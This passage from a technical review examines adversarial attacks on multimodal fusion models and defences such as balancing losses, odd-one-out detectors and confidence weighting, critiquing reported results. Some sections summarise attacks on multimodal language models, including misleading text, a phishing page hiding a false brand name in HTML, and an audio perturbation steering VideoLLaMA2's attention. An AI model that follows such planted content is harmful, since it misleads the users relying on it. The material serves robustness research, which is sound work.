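Suppose the picture is the sensitive input. For a chosen item i and another item j, the method first looks for a small change to the visual features $x_v$ that makes item i resemble item j:

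$$x_v' = \arg\min_z \|g_i(z) - g_j(x_v)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - x_v\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

Here $g_i$ and $g_j$ give the items' visual embeddings, and ten steps of PGD approximate the minimum. Write $\tilde e_i^{\,v}$ for the resulting embedding of item i. A score is the dot product of the user's embedding with the item's, so the method can compute how much the change takes from item i's visual score and compare this with item i's lead in the text score:

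$$s_v = e_u^v \cdot (e_i^v - \tilde e_i^{\,v}), \qquad s_t = e_u^t \cdot (e_i^t - e_j^t), \qquad L_{\text{balance}} = \max(s_v - s_t,\, 0).$$

Training minimises $L_{\text{BPR}}$ plus λ times the balance loss, which is computed for a few dozen sampled examples per batch. In an invented example where the visual and text scores are added, item i leads by 1 on the picture and by 0.5 on the text, and an attack can lower its visual score by 2. The balance loss is then 1.5, and the attack reduces item i's total lead from 1.5 to −0.5. The loss reaches zero once the text lead reaches 2, and item i then stays ahead by 1 under the same attack.

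In the margin bound, $s_v$ estimates the damage ηε that an attacker can do through one input, and the defence requires the other input's contribution to be at least as large. This requirement is stricter than necessary for an attack on the picture, because it ignores the lead that the picture supplies. But it also assumes that the text stays clean, and in the study's own tests the text does not.

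#### Results, and two puzzles

The table gives Recall@20 on the Baby dataset under attack, in percent. Recall@20 is the share of a user's held-out items that appear among the top 20 recommendations. On clean data, the undefended models scored between 6.32% and 8.54%.

| Model | Undefended | Pictures only | Text only | Adversarial training | Balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMGCN | 3.00 | 0.34 | 4.23 | 3.32 | 5.14 |
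| VBPR | 2.46 | 2.56 | 1.64 | 3.57 | 5.02 |
| GRCN | 5.10 | 5.23 | 5.45 | 5.38 | 6.02 |
| SLMRec | 3.78 | 3.55 | 5.47 | 5.33 | 5.90 |
| MMGCL | 5.10 | 5.96 | 6.28 | 6.37 | 6.92 |

Balancing did best for every model. It beat the best alternative by a relative average of 18% on Baby and 9% on Clothing. It lowered clean recall on Baby by an average of 2.9%, compared with 8.4% for adversarial training. Shang and colleagues tested two of the models at several attack sizes, from 2.5% to 10% of the feature length, and balancing did best at every size.

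It is less clear why balancing works. Shang and colleagues choose the sensitive input by dataset, treating pictures as sensitive on Baby and text as sensitive on Clothing. Yet for VBPR on Baby, the text-only model did worse under attack than the picture-only one, though their clean recall was almost the same. If text was also the more sensitive input in the fused VBPR model, the method treated the wrong input as sensitive. Balancing still doubled that model's recall under attack. Swapping the roles of the two inputs would show how much the choice matters.

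GRCN's margins are also puzzling. Shang and colleagues write that balancing strengthened the text margin, but it fell from 0.656 to 0.135. The visual margin fell further, so text gained only in relative terms. This is a legitimate way to lower the balance loss, because the loss shrinks when the attack has less visual score to remove, and scaling all scores down doesn't change a ranking. The text margin remaining under attack (0.089) was now slightly larger than the loss in visual margin (0.083), as the theory requires. But the fused margin kept only 53% of its clean value under attack, compared with 58% before balancing, so the averages don't explain the better recall.

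The tests used a weak, single-step attack and always attacked both inputs of the fused models together. Balancing makes GRCN depend relatively more on text. Attacking each input separately would have shown whether text then became the easiest target.

### CLIP: a conclusion its numbers don't support

*Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) attacked the image and text inputs of CLIP separately. CLIP encodes pictures and captions into a shared space, and its task here was to recognise hateful memes. The metric was F1, which combines the share of flagged memes that are hateful with the share of hateful memes that the model flags.

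| Input attacked | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.00 | 75.00 |
| Image | 64.00 | 62.34 |
| Text | 63.55 | 62.29 |
| Both | 62.60 | 61.12 |

The paper's scores don't support its conclusion that CLIP's image side is consistently weaker. Text attacks did very slightly more damage than image attacks. All six scores under attack lie between 61 and 64, regardless of how strong the attack was or how many inputs it covered. The scores may have hit a floor, which would hide any real difference between the inputs.

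The paper also reports that image perturbations moved the embeddings further than text perturbations did. A shift in the embeddings affects the prediction only as far as the classifier gives weight to it, so this result doesn't show that the image is easier to attack. The paper reports no test with either input removed, so we don't know which one the model relied on more.

Adversarial training on one encoder recovered much of the loss. Retraining the image encoder raised F1 under PGD image attacks from 62.34 to 71.65 when the text was clean. Retraining only the text encoder raised F1 under text attacks from 62.29 to 72.76. According to *Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models*, complete recovery requires retraining both encoders, but the model with both retrained reached 71.39 under PGD, 3.6 points short of 75.

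Under FGSM, the model with only its image encoder retrained scored 70.10 when the text was clean and 62.12 when an attacker also changed the text. The second score is no better than the original model's 62.60, so the retraining gave no protection once both inputs were attacked. Under PGD, the same comparison gave 71.65 and 71.76, which is odd because the text encoder had not changed and a text attack should still have lowered the score. One possible explanation is that the perturbations were computed on the original model and were less effective against the retrained one. The scores also don't cover attacks on only the undefended input, the case in which this kind of training backfired with camera and lidar.

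### Language models that read images

Multimodal large language models, which take text, images and sometimes sound, have no pair of fusion weights to inspect. Researchers therefore usually measure which input a model prefers by giving it inputs that contradict each other and checking which one its answer matches. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) uses text, image and audio that each point to a different answer, and defines preference for a modality as the probability that the model's answer agrees with it.

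Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested ten models on questions about images, adding a description that GPT-4o had written to support a wrong answer. They took the cases where a model's text-only and image-only answers differed, and computed

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{p_{\text{text}}}{p_{\text{text}} + p_{\text{image}}},$$

where each p is the share of cases in which the answer to the combined input matched that input's answer. On everyday photographs, LLaVA-NeXT-7B had a text preference ratio of 86%, and the false descriptions cut its accuracy from 79% to 29%. Claude Sonnet had a ratio of 10% and lost no accuracy.

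A stronger preference for text did not always mean a larger drop in accuracy, though. Qwen2-VL-7B had a ratio of 29% and Molmo-7B-D one of 59%, but misleading text lowered Qwen2-VL's accuracy by 35 points and Molmo's by only 27. The ratio ignores answers that match neither input, and misleading text can evidently lead a model to a wrong answer other than the one in the text.

Deng and colleagues also tested a more realistic attack, in which a phishing site hides another company's name in its HTML. When the models were given both the HTML and a screenshot, Molmo's accuracy at naming the brand fell from 87% to 41%. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell by only 3 points, and GPT-4o's did not fall.

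#### The preference for text has not held up

Those models are now old, and newer results don't support a general preference for text. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave each model two passages, one as ordinary text and the other as an image of text, that contradicted each other and what the model had learned in training. They scored preference from −100 (always text) to +100 (always image).

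The order of the passages often decided the result. Changing it switched the preference of 8 of the 13 models on one dataset and 6 on the other. InternVL3-8B scored −93 with the image first and +59 with the text first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the image in both orders, but by around 80 on one dataset and by 4 and 19 on the other. The two LLaVA models favoured text throughout, which agrees with Deng and colleagues' result for that family. The images were pictures of paragraphs, so Lee and colleagues' findings may not carry over to photographs.

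A model's preference for image or text can also change with the quality of an input. When *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) blurred the images shown to Qwen3, accuracy on the image alone declined gradually. When contradictory text was present, the same blurring made the model switch abruptly from answers that matched the image to answers that matched the text. An attacker who can only degrade the image may therefore be able to make the model follow the text, and measuring preference only on clean inputs would miss this.

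#### Rebalancing attention

A model that detected the contradiction could at least warn the user. Wu, Kale and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, found that models including GPT-4o and LLaVA-NeXT detected conflicts about 90% of the time when both pieces of evidence were of the same kind. When one was text and the other an image, the rate fell as low as 3%. The models detected conflicts between two images about as easily as conflicts between two texts, so poor image recognition doesn't explain the drop.

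The researchers attribute the imbalance to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer decides how much each piece of the input contributes. In LLaVA-NeXT, text contributed more than images. Attention weights come from applying a softmax to raw scores, and its output doesn't change if every score rises or falls by the same amount. A model can therefore give all image pieces scores that are 2 points too low and still work just as well on images alone. But if the input also includes an equal number of text pieces, and all the scores would be equal without that offset, the images get only 1/(1 + e²), or 12%, of the attention.

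This explains why adding text examples and image examples to the training set hardly helped. Wu, Kale and Raghunathan instead joined a text task and an image task into a single example and trained Qwen2.5-VL to answer both. The attention imbalance fell by 34%, and the model detected twice as many conflicts between text and image. Scores on four difficult image benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 4.4 points. Raising the image's attention scores by hand in LLaVA-NeXT also improved conflict detection by 18 points. This is good evidence that attention is part of the cause.

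They ran no adversarial attacks. More attention to images should make false text less persuasive, but it may also give a perturbed image more influence over the answer.

A survey by Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, lists uneven reliance on inputs and uneven vulnerability as separate weaknesses. It cites Deng and colleagues' finding that models favour text for the first, and work in which images and video were the vulnerable inputs for the second. Together, these findings suggest that models rely on text but are easiest to attack through images. However, the evidence comes from different studies of different models, and Lee and colleagues' results have since weakened the claim that models rely on text.

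The evidence that images are the easiest input to attack may partly reflect what researchers choose to attack. Of the 65 works whose experiments Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve image or video inputs. One likely reason is that gradient attacks are easier to run on pixels than on words.

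## Detecting and excluding the attacked input

Rebalancing and adversarial training fix each input's influence during training, so an input that has been tampered with keeps its influence. The alternative is to choose which inputs to use for each example. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), a different team from the Yang and colleagues who designed CRMT, trained networks with three inputs to detect the attacked one and exclude it. The defence worked very well for detecting cars, where any two inputs were nearly as good as all three. It helped less where one input carried information that the others lacked.

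### The odd-one-out network

The method starts with an ordinary fusion network with k inputs, trained on clean data, and freezes its encoders. It adds a small network o that takes the features from all the encoders, z = (z₁, …, z_k), and outputs k + 1 probabilities. The first k are the probabilities that each input was attacked, and the last is the probability that no input was attacked.

The original fusion step gives way to k + 1 small fusion networks. For i up to k, the network e_i combines every input except input i, while e_{k+1} combines them all. The result is a weighted sum:

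$$z_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o(z)_i \, e_i(z).$$

If o gives the camera a probability of 0.95, the fusion network that ignores the camera gets 95% of the weight in the sum. The camera's features can then directly affect the sum only through the other 5%.

Each training step uses one clean version of an example and k attacked versions, one per input. PGD computes the attacks against the complete model, including o. Writing z_i* for the features of input i under attack and z₋ᵢ for the clean features of the others, the detection loss is

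$$L_{\text{odd}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log o(z)_{k+1} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log o(z_i^*, z_{-i})_i\right].$$

The model must also perform the task correctly on all k + 1 versions. This amounts to adversarial training of the fusion layers alone, and the attacks also serve as labelled examples for the detector.

Freezing the encoders saves a lot of training when they are large. In the driving model, only 6.8 million of the 208 million parameters need training on attacked data. But in the action-recognition model, the fusion part is bigger than the encoders, and about two-thirds of the parameters still need training.

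### Two clean inputs don't automatically outvote the third

Yang, Lin and colleagues found that an attack on one input often defeats an undefended network with three inputs, and that such a network may do no better than one that has only the attacked input. On their action-recognition task, accuracy fell to 0.0% whichever input they attacked. The attacker didn't need to know how the network combined its inputs, since perturbations computed on a single-input classifier still cut the three-input network's accuracy to 0.4% or less.

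Averaging the predictions of three separate networks also failed. Unlike a vote, which counts each input once, an average of scores doesn't limit how much one input can contribute. If two clean inputs each put the right class ahead by 4 points and an attack makes the third put a wrong class ahead by 20, the wrong class wins by 12 points in total.

Averaging outputs can work when the inputs are nearly interchangeable. In a preliminary experiment on UCF101, the researchers treated several frames of a video as separate inputs, attacked one, and averaged the outputs. Accuracy under attack was 46.9% with two frames, 62.0% with three and 67.0% with five, compared with 72% to 74% on clean frames. Joining the frames before the first layer gave only 16% to 23% accuracy under attack, probably because the attacked frame then disturbs the features of the clean ones.

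### Results with three inputs

The main tests used three datasets:

- **EPIC-Kitchens:** 39,596 clips filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, with video frames, optical flow and audio. The model has to name a verb and a noun, and an action counts as correct only if both are right.
- **KITTI:** the driving dataset used in earlier experiments, with a camera image, a depth map from lidar and a depth map estimated from stereo cameras.
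- **CMU-MOSI:** 93 videos of film reviews cut into short segments, with text, audio and video, for telling positive from negative opinions.

The attacks were ten-step PGD, except on text, where the attacker replaced one word per sentence. "Gated fusion" is an older design that multiplies each input's features by a learned gate. The researchers trained it on single-source attacks too. The last column comes from a separate network trained on clean data without the attacked input, and roughly shows what a perfect detector could achieve. Figures are accuracy (%) for EPIC-Kitchens and CMU-MOSI, and average precision (%) on cars for KITTI.

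| Attacked input | Undefended | Gated fusion | Odd-one-out | Input left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens, none | 30.2 | 30.6 | 31.4 | – |
| Video frames | **0.0** | **6.2** | **16.8** | 21.9 |
| Optical flow | **0.0** | 14.3 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| Audio | **0.0** | 7.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
| KITTI, none | 93.5 | 89.4 | 90.6 | – |
| Camera | 14.3 | 57.2 | **85.1** | 90.4 |
| Lidar depth | **1.6** | 46.5 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
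| Stereo depth | 3.6 | **41.6** | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| CMU-MOSI, none | 79.8 | 78.8 | 82.0 | – |
| Audio | 56.9 | 69.3 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| Video | 51.2 | 64.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| Text | **39.5** | **59.4** | **66.1** | 69.8 |

Bold marks each model's worst single-source result. The odd-one-out network improved this result on every dataset, and no input became easier to attack. The network also came within about 2 to 5 points of the last column throughout. Clean performance fell only slightly, and the drop on KITTI is within the variation between three splits of the validation data.

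#### A doubtful baseline

Yang, Lin and colleagues compared the odd-one-out network with end-to-end adversarial training on only one dataset, CMU-MOSI. Adversarial training scored 74.4% under attacks on audio, 70.3% on video and 69.9% on text, all slightly better than the odd-one-out network. On clean data it scored 61.2%, about 21 points worse than the odd-one-out network. The researchers conclude that their method gives up a little robustness in exchange for much better clean accuracy.

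But a model can't be more accurate under the worst attack than on clean data, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged. The baseline's true worst-case accuracy is therefore at most its clean accuracy, 61.2%, which is below the odd-one-out network's 66.1% (itself an upper limit). Perhaps the baseline trained too little on clean examples. It may also have learned to read the label from the perturbation, which the attacker computes using the correct label. Either way, this baseline is weak evidence of how well adversarial training could work on the task.

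### How much of the gain comes from detection?

The detector was right far more often than the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Nothing attacked | First input | Second input | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens | 66.8 | 73.4 (frames) | 88.6 (flow) | 84.7 (audio) |
| KITTI | 96.2 | 93.5 (camera) | 98.2 (lidar) | 98.0 (stereo) |
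| CMU-MOSI | 94.8 | 95.3 (audio) | 91.2 (video) | 86.4 (text) |

On EPIC-Kitchens, the detector wrongly flagged a third of the clean clips as attacked. This did not visibly reduce accuracy on clean clips, presumably because two inputs are often enough to recognise the action.

A control experiment replaced the trained detector with a random one. Accuracy under attack fell back to 0.0% on EPIC-Kitchens, and the scores for cars on KITTI fell to between 1% and 18%, so the trained detector is essential on these two datasets. On CMU-MOSI, the model with the random detector still scored 61.7% under its worst single-source attack. The full method beat the undefended network by 27 points there, and the version with the random detector kept 22 of them, so most of the gain seems to come from training the fusion layers on attacked data. However, the random detector lowered clean accuracy by about 7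 points.

It is less certain that the detector works by comparing the inputs. It trains on features that PGD has distorted, and these may look abnormal on their own. Yang, Lin and colleagues point out that detection was most accurate on KITTI, where the inputs overlap most, which fits with comparison. A more direct test would replace one input with a genuine recording from a different example. The recording would not look distorted, so the detector could catch it only by comparing the inputs.

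### What is left after exclusion

In the notation of the margin bound, an ordinary fusion network is safe from an attack on input i if its lead S is larger than η_iε. Suppose instead that a perfect detector removes input i and the other weights stay the same. The prediction then survives if

$$\sum_{m \ne i} c_m \zeta_m + \beta > 0.$$

Neither ε nor τ appears here. Exclusion therefore works against an attack of any size, however fragile the encoder is, but only if the other inputs favour the right class by themselves. If the attacked input supplied 6 points of lead and the other two supply 1 and −2, excluding it leaves a lead of −1, so the prediction is wrong even with a perfect detector.

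Imbalance limits this defence because the detector cannot recover information that only the excluded input contained. On CMU-MOSI, text alone gives 75.2% accuracy, while video and audio together give 69.8%, hardly more than video alone (69.1%). The food classifier in the previous section does much worse, scoring only 5% without its text.

Imbalance may also make attacks harder to detect. On all three datasets, the detector was worst at catching attacks on the input whose removal hurts performance the most: the frames on EPIC-Kitchens, the text on CMU-MOSI and (for cars) the camera on KITTI. This makes sense if the detector works by comparing inputs, since it can't check information that only one input contains. Three datasets are too few to establish the pattern, and word replacement may be harder to detect than PGD for reasons unrelated to imbalance.

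Training-time rebalancing could help more with a detector than alone. On Kinetics-Sounds, Gradient Blending helped much more when the audio was missing than when it was under attack. A perfect detector that dropped the attacked audio would achieve the larger gain. But such a detector is much harder to build for Kinetics-Sounds because it has only two inputs.

### Why two inputs are harder

If a camera shows a pedestrian and lidar shows an empty road, an attacker may have added the pedestrian to the image or removed it from the scan. Both attacks produce the same pair of inputs, so the disagreement alone can't show which input is false. A third independent input can reveal the attacked one, because the two clean inputs agree with each other. Yang, Lin and colleagues therefore limit their method to cases with three or more inputs, only one of which is under attack.

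A similar limit appears in control engineering when a system's state has to be worked out from its sensors. According to *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025), earlier methods fail once an attacker controls more than half of the sensors. The paper offers two methods that can still succeed under certain conditions, so a majority of uncompromised sensors isn't always necessary when other information is available.

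The inputs also have to be independent, and some in the main tests are not. Optical flow is computed from the video frames, so anyone who alters the video can also alter the flow. A sticker on a car would show up in both the camera image and the stereo pair. In both cases the attacker may control two of the three inputs, and the clean one is then the one that doesn't match the others. The tests perturbed each input separately, so they don't cover this.

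An attacker can also avoid making the inputs disagree. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) places false lidar points in line with a real object in the camera image, so the two sensors appear to agree. Several defences that check for consistency missed nearly all of these attacks.

#### Choosing between camera and lidar

A network can choose between two inputs when one is obviously bad. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector with three decoders, one for the camera, one for lidar and one for both. A router picks one decoder for each possible object. The researchers trained the router by switching off the camera in a third of cases and lidar in another third.

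The router sent every object to the lidar decoder when all the camera images were blank, and 92% of objects to the camera decoder when there were no lidar points. A blank image is recognizably faulty, so the router doesn't need a third sensor to identify which one failed. Park and colleagues didn't test adversarial images, which look normal.

Their results show how much the detector's accuracy after exclusion depends on which sensor remains. Its mean average precision was 71.2% with both sensors, 63.6% without the camera and 42.5% without lidar. Even if every attack were detected, this model would be much less accurate once an attacked lidar was excluded.

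### Could an attacker fool the detector?

Yang, Lin and colleagues call their attacks adaptive because they ran PGD with full knowledge of the defended model, including gradients through the detector. On EPIC-Kitchens they also tried attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label, attacks on the encoders' features, and attacks transferred from single-input classifiers. The defended model's lowest action accuracy in these tests was 17.5%, so none did more damage than the main attack.

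PGD might still get stuck against this kind of model. At the first step, the input is clean and the detector excludes nothing, so the gradient points towards a perturbation that damages the prediction. As the perturbation grows, the detector detects it and shifts the weight to the fusion network that ignores the attacked input. The attack can then progress mainly by changing the detector's output. But a softmax probability p changes with its own score at a rate of p(1 − p), which at p = 0.99 is only 4% of the rate at p = 0.5. Ten steps may therefore be too few for the attack to escape.

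A stronger attack would raise the task loss while also making the detector report that no input was attacked, or blame a clean one. Blaming a clean input is worse, because the model would then discard good information and keep the attacked input. The researchers report results for neither attack. They also report only one perturbation budget per input, although a smaller perturbation could do more damage if it escapes detection. The detection rates on KITTI may therefore be high only because the attack wasn't designed to evade the detector.

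Attention in newer, transformer-based models also weights the inputs afresh for each example, and *SoundBreak* shows that an attacker can exploit this. A perturbation trained only to draw VideoLLaMA2's attention towards the audio made the model wrongly answer 56% of the multiple-choice questions it had previously got right. Combining this objective with others, including one that distorts the audio encoder's features, raised the figure to 96%.

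### Confidence is a poor guide

Many fusion methods weight each input by how confident the model is about it. This needs no separate detector, but attacks can make a model give wrong predictions with high confidence. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks*, tested eight such methods by using PGD to attack one randomly chosen input out of three to five. On PIE, a set of 680 face images, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 18.8% for QMF and from 90.9% to 11.3% for PDF.

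For a third method, ECML, the estimated uncertainty went down under attack while accuracy fell from 93.7% to 41.6%. Its formula suggests why. The network outputs an amount of evidence e_k for each of K classes, and the uncertainty is

$$u = \frac{K}{K + \sum_k e_k}.$$

With ten classes and 10 units of evidence in total, the uncertainty u is 0.5. An attack that adds 80 units of evidence for a wrong class lowers u to 0.1, which makes the attacked input look like the most reliable one.

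Wang, Duan and colleagues' own method, RDML, trains an evidence network on clean and attacked data, then uses it to split each input's features into trustworthy and suspect parts. It tries to repair the suspect part and reduces the weight of anything that still looks unreliable. RDML kept 89.0% accuracy on PIE under attack. Accuracy fell to 5.4% when the split was removed. Removing the final reweighting step cut it by only 1.2 points, much less than the variation between runs. Most of the benefit evidently comes from filtering features within each input.

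The 89.0% is open to doubt because accuracy rose to 94.3% when the researchers tripled the attack budget. A larger budget can't make the worst attack weaker, so PGD must have missed it. Wang, Duan and colleagues also report averages over randomly chosen inputs, so the worst single-source accuracy is unknown. Their three inputs on PIE are sets of features computed from the same photograph, so a real attacker who changed the photograph would change all three.

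Even without an attacker, confidence is an unreliable guide to which input to trust. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026), a system that fused text with tabular data had an error rate of 45.0% on Reddit data when the text channel failed. Weighting the channels by confidence left the error at 45.0%, because the broken channel's confidence stayed high. Weighting them by a separate measure of competence reduced the error to 30.9%, but competence weighting didn't help when the text channel failed on a second dataset.

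Confidence weighting can also reduce the benefit of rebalancing. *Multimodal Negative Learning* trains weaker inputs to have larger margins, but its gains were smaller when the fusion step favoured confident inputs, because that step gives weaker inputs less weight.

For self-driving cars, excluding the attacked sensor is still mostly a recommendation. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on their perception systems, still lists a need for fusion that detects inconsistent sensors. Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating each sensor's reliability and falling back on the others when one is badly degraded. This fallback could help the camera-radar systems they tested only if the radar became good enough to work without the camera.

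## Methods that keep the imbalance

Most rebalancing methods are designed to make the modalities contribute about equally. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that this is the wrong goal, because some modalities contain more information about the answer than others. Their methods raise accuracy on clean data, and two also help with noisy inputs, but none of the papers includes a test against a worst-case attack.

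### The case against equal contributions

The clearest derivation comes from Wei, Luo and Luo (2025), in *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning*. Suppose a model's score is w₁s₁ + w₂s₂, where the weights add up to 1 and each input's score s varies randomly with variance V. If the two scores vary independently, the fused score has variance w₁²V₁ + w₂²V₂, which is smallest when

$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = \frac{V_2}{V_1}.$$

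Equal weights are therefore best only if the variances are equal. On AVE, a set of 4,143 clips showing 28 kinds of event, the estimated best ratio was about 3 to 1 in favour of audio.

This argument is about random variation, which isn't what an attacker exploits. An input can be steady on clean data and still be easy to attack. Equal contributions also aren't optimal in the margin bound with fixed margins, but there the best ratio depends on τ, the limit on how fast an attack can change a margin.

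*PDMP* instead favours the input that gives higher accuracy when a network trains on it alone. On CREMA-D, video alone reaches 62.17% and audio alone 57.27%, but joint training makes the network rely on audio. The most accurate model relied somewhat more on video, with audio scores 0.71 times as large as the video scores. Gao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Reinforcing against Multi-modal Representation Bias*, add that strengthening only the weak input can easily make the strong one worse.

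The evidence that balancing lowers accuracy on AVE is mixed. Wei and colleagues and *PDMP* both report that accuracy fell from 66.15% to 65.62% with OGM and to 63.62% with PMR. But in the same tests, GB raised it to 67.40%, and a method that trains the encoders in turn raised it to 70.92%. Xiong and colleagues found that PMR raised accuracy on AVE from 69.65% to 70.89%.

The CREMA-D results are also hard to reconcile. Wei and colleagues found that multiplying the audio gradient by 5 raised accuracy, even though audio was already ahead. *PDMP*, by largely the same researchers, divided the audio gradient by 15, multiplied the video gradient by 15, and raised accuracy from 58.83% to 80.21%. Perhaps the original network was undertrained, so larger steps for either modality helped. Multiplying the whole network's learning rate by 15 raised accuracy to 63.45%, so undertraining may explain part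 of the gain, but most of it remains unexplained.

### Multimodal Negative Learning

*Multimodal Negative Learning* argues against training a weak input to imitate a strong one. In an audio-video test, imitation made the video branch misclassify clips that only it had previously classified correctly. The paper proposes using the strong input to guide the weak one only on which classes to rule out, because this is easier than finding the right class.

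The method applies to models that compute class scores from each input separately and take a weighted average of those scores. For input m, the unimodal confidence margin ξ_m is the score of the right class y minus the score of the rival class j. The lower bound on the size of a successful attack has the same form as Yang and colleagues' joint radius, with ξ as the margin, the averaging weight as the integration factor, and no bias term.

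*Multimodal Negative Learning* says that its method provably tightens this bound by enlarging ξ. But this holds only if τ doesn't also rise, and the training loss doesn't limit τ.

#### The loss

For each training example, the method first chooses a guide. One input can guide the other only if it gives the right class a higher probability and a larger margin over the closest rival class. Suppose audio gives the right class 50% and a rival 45%, while video gives the right class 40% and six rivals 10% each. Audio has the higher probability but video has the larger margin, so neither guides the other.

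Let p be the guide's class probabilities and q those of the other input. The added loss is

$$L_{\text{neg}} = -\sum_{k \ne y} p_k \log q_k,$$

and only q changes in response to it. Each input also has its own cross-entropy loss, as in GB, and there is one more for the fused prediction.

As printed, the added loss falls when q_k rises, so by itself it moves probability from the right class to the wrong ones instead of suppressing them. It makes sense only together with the cross-entropy loss. If the guide gives the right class 70% and two wrong classes 20% and 10%, and both losses are weighted equally, the combined loss is lowest when the weak input's prediction is 77%, 15% and 8% (1, 0.2 and 0.1 divided by their total). A class that the guide has ruled out would get almost nothing. The guide therefore influences how the weak input's remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes.

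The formula therefore doesn't guarantee larger margins. In the example, the weak input's ideal margin over the first wrong class is log(1/0.2), or 1.6, whereas cross-entropy alone always rewards a larger one. The researchers still measured larger margins for the weak input on validation clips from CREMA-D, possibly because the softer target reduces overfitting. The softer target may have another advantage, because it weakens the incentive to scale up the features, a loophole in PMR and in the first step of CRMT. The paper doesn't report measurements of τ, which would show whether this happens.

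#### Results with noisy inputs

The researchers added noise to half of the inputs, using Gaussian noise for images, background noise for audio, and blanks for text. The table gives accuracy in percent over five runs, first for plain averaging and then with the new method.

| Dataset | Clean | Noise level 5 | Noise level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVSA (sentiment; image and text) | 76.88 → 79.50 | 63.46 → 74.03 | 55.16 → 63.01 |
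| Food101 (image and text) | 90.69 → 92.77 | 68.49 → 75.16 | 57.99 → 62.06 |
| NYU Depth V2 (rooms; colour and depth) | 70.03 → 71.05 | 64.37 → 67.02 | 60.55 → 63.81 |
| CREMA-D (audio and video) | 68.04 → 73.71 | 64.25 → 70.35 | 52.39 → 57.26 |

On MVSA, level-5 noise reduced performance by 13.4 points without the method and 5.5 points with it. On CREMA-D, level-10 noise reduced performance by about 16 points with or without the method, so the gain there came from a better classifier. The CREMA-D baseline was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points at level 10.

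Most of the gain on MVSA doesn't depend on the paper's main idea, which is to keep the guide from influencing the correct class. When the guide influenced all classes, accuracy at level 5 was 72.16%. Excluding the correct class added only 1.9 of the 10.6 points gained over plain averaging.

### Noise that amounts to a missing input

On Food101, the stronger noise (level 10) reduced a text-only network's accuracy from 86.46% to 43.88% and an image-only network's from 64.62% to 33.03%. Both are almost exactly half the clean figure, which suggests that the noise made half of the inputs useless and left the others unchanged.

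The fused scores fit this reading. If the noise hits images and text independently, the examples split evenly into those that keep both inputs, only the image, only the text, and neither. A model that perfectly ignored every ruined input would then score about (92.8 + 64.6 + 86.5 + 1)/4, or 61%. The new method scored 62.06%, so the test shows only that it copes with missing inputs about as well as possible on this dataset.

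An attacked input can do more harm than a missing one, as GB's results on Kinetics-Sounds showed. A method can also tolerate noise well and still be easy to attack. PDF, a fusion method that weights inputs by confidence, scored 74.40% on MVSA with level-5 noise, 10.9 points better than plain averaging. But it lost most of its accuracy when Wang, Duan and colleagues attacked one of its inputs on a set of face images. The datasets differ, so this doesn't predict how Multimodal Negative Learning would do under attack.

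### A budget for each input

IIBalance, by Xiong and colleagues, sets each input's share of the influence before joint training starts. It trains a network on each input alone and measures how confident that network is:

$$B_m = 1 - \text{average of } H(p_m),$$

where H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, scaled to run from 0 (certain) to 1 (completely unsure). A softmax with a temperature of 0.07 turns these values into shares. Small differences matter a lot at this temperature: values of 0.5 and 0.4 give shares of 81% and 19%. The measure also rewards confidence, whether or not the network is right. Since IIBalance computes it on training examples, an input that a network has merely memorised could get a large budget.

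Training then pulls the weaker input's features towards the stronger input's average features for each class, with a strength proportional to the difference between their shares. For each prediction, an input's weight is proportional to the product of its share, a learned factor and e^(−u), where u is the entropy of that input's own prediction.

Since u lies between 0 and 1, uncertainty alone can reduce a weight by a factor of at most 2.7. If the shares are 80% and 20%, the stronger input keeps the larger weight even when its uncertainty is at the maximum and the other's is zero, unless the learned factor offsets the difference. This would be a weakness if an attacker targeted the stronger input.

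IIBalance raised accuracy from 70.83% to 86.45% on CREMA-D and from 69.65% to 78.23% on AVE. Although it was designed to avoid forced balance, it trained the encoders much more evenly than OGM, which was designed to balance them. On Kinetics-Sounds, IIBalance's audio branch scored 61.32% and its video branch 60.17%, compared with 51.09% and 37.86% for OGM.

The unequal budget contributed little to the gain. Replacing it with equal shares reduced the gain by 0.8 to 1.4 points, while removing the pull towards the stronger input reduced it by 2.7 to 4.1. The comparison isn't entirely clear, because the printed formula would also switch off the pull when the shares are equal. The researchers must have set the pull's strength in some other way.

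### Speeding up the input that contributes most

Contribution-guided asymmetric learning, by Xu and colleagues, gives each input a score of φ × R during training, where φ is how much the input adds to the log-probability of the right answer. R is the average of the input's remaining room for improvement and its recent rate of improvement. A softmax turns the scores into shares, and the method multiplies each encoder's gradient by 1 plus its share, so every encoder takes at least its normal step and at most twice that.

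The method doesn't always favour the stronger input. Suppose audio has φ = 0.8 and is 70% accurate, video has φ = 0.3 and is 30% accurate, and neither is currently improving. R is then 0.15 for audio and 0.35 for video, so their scores are nearly tied at 0.12 and 0.105.

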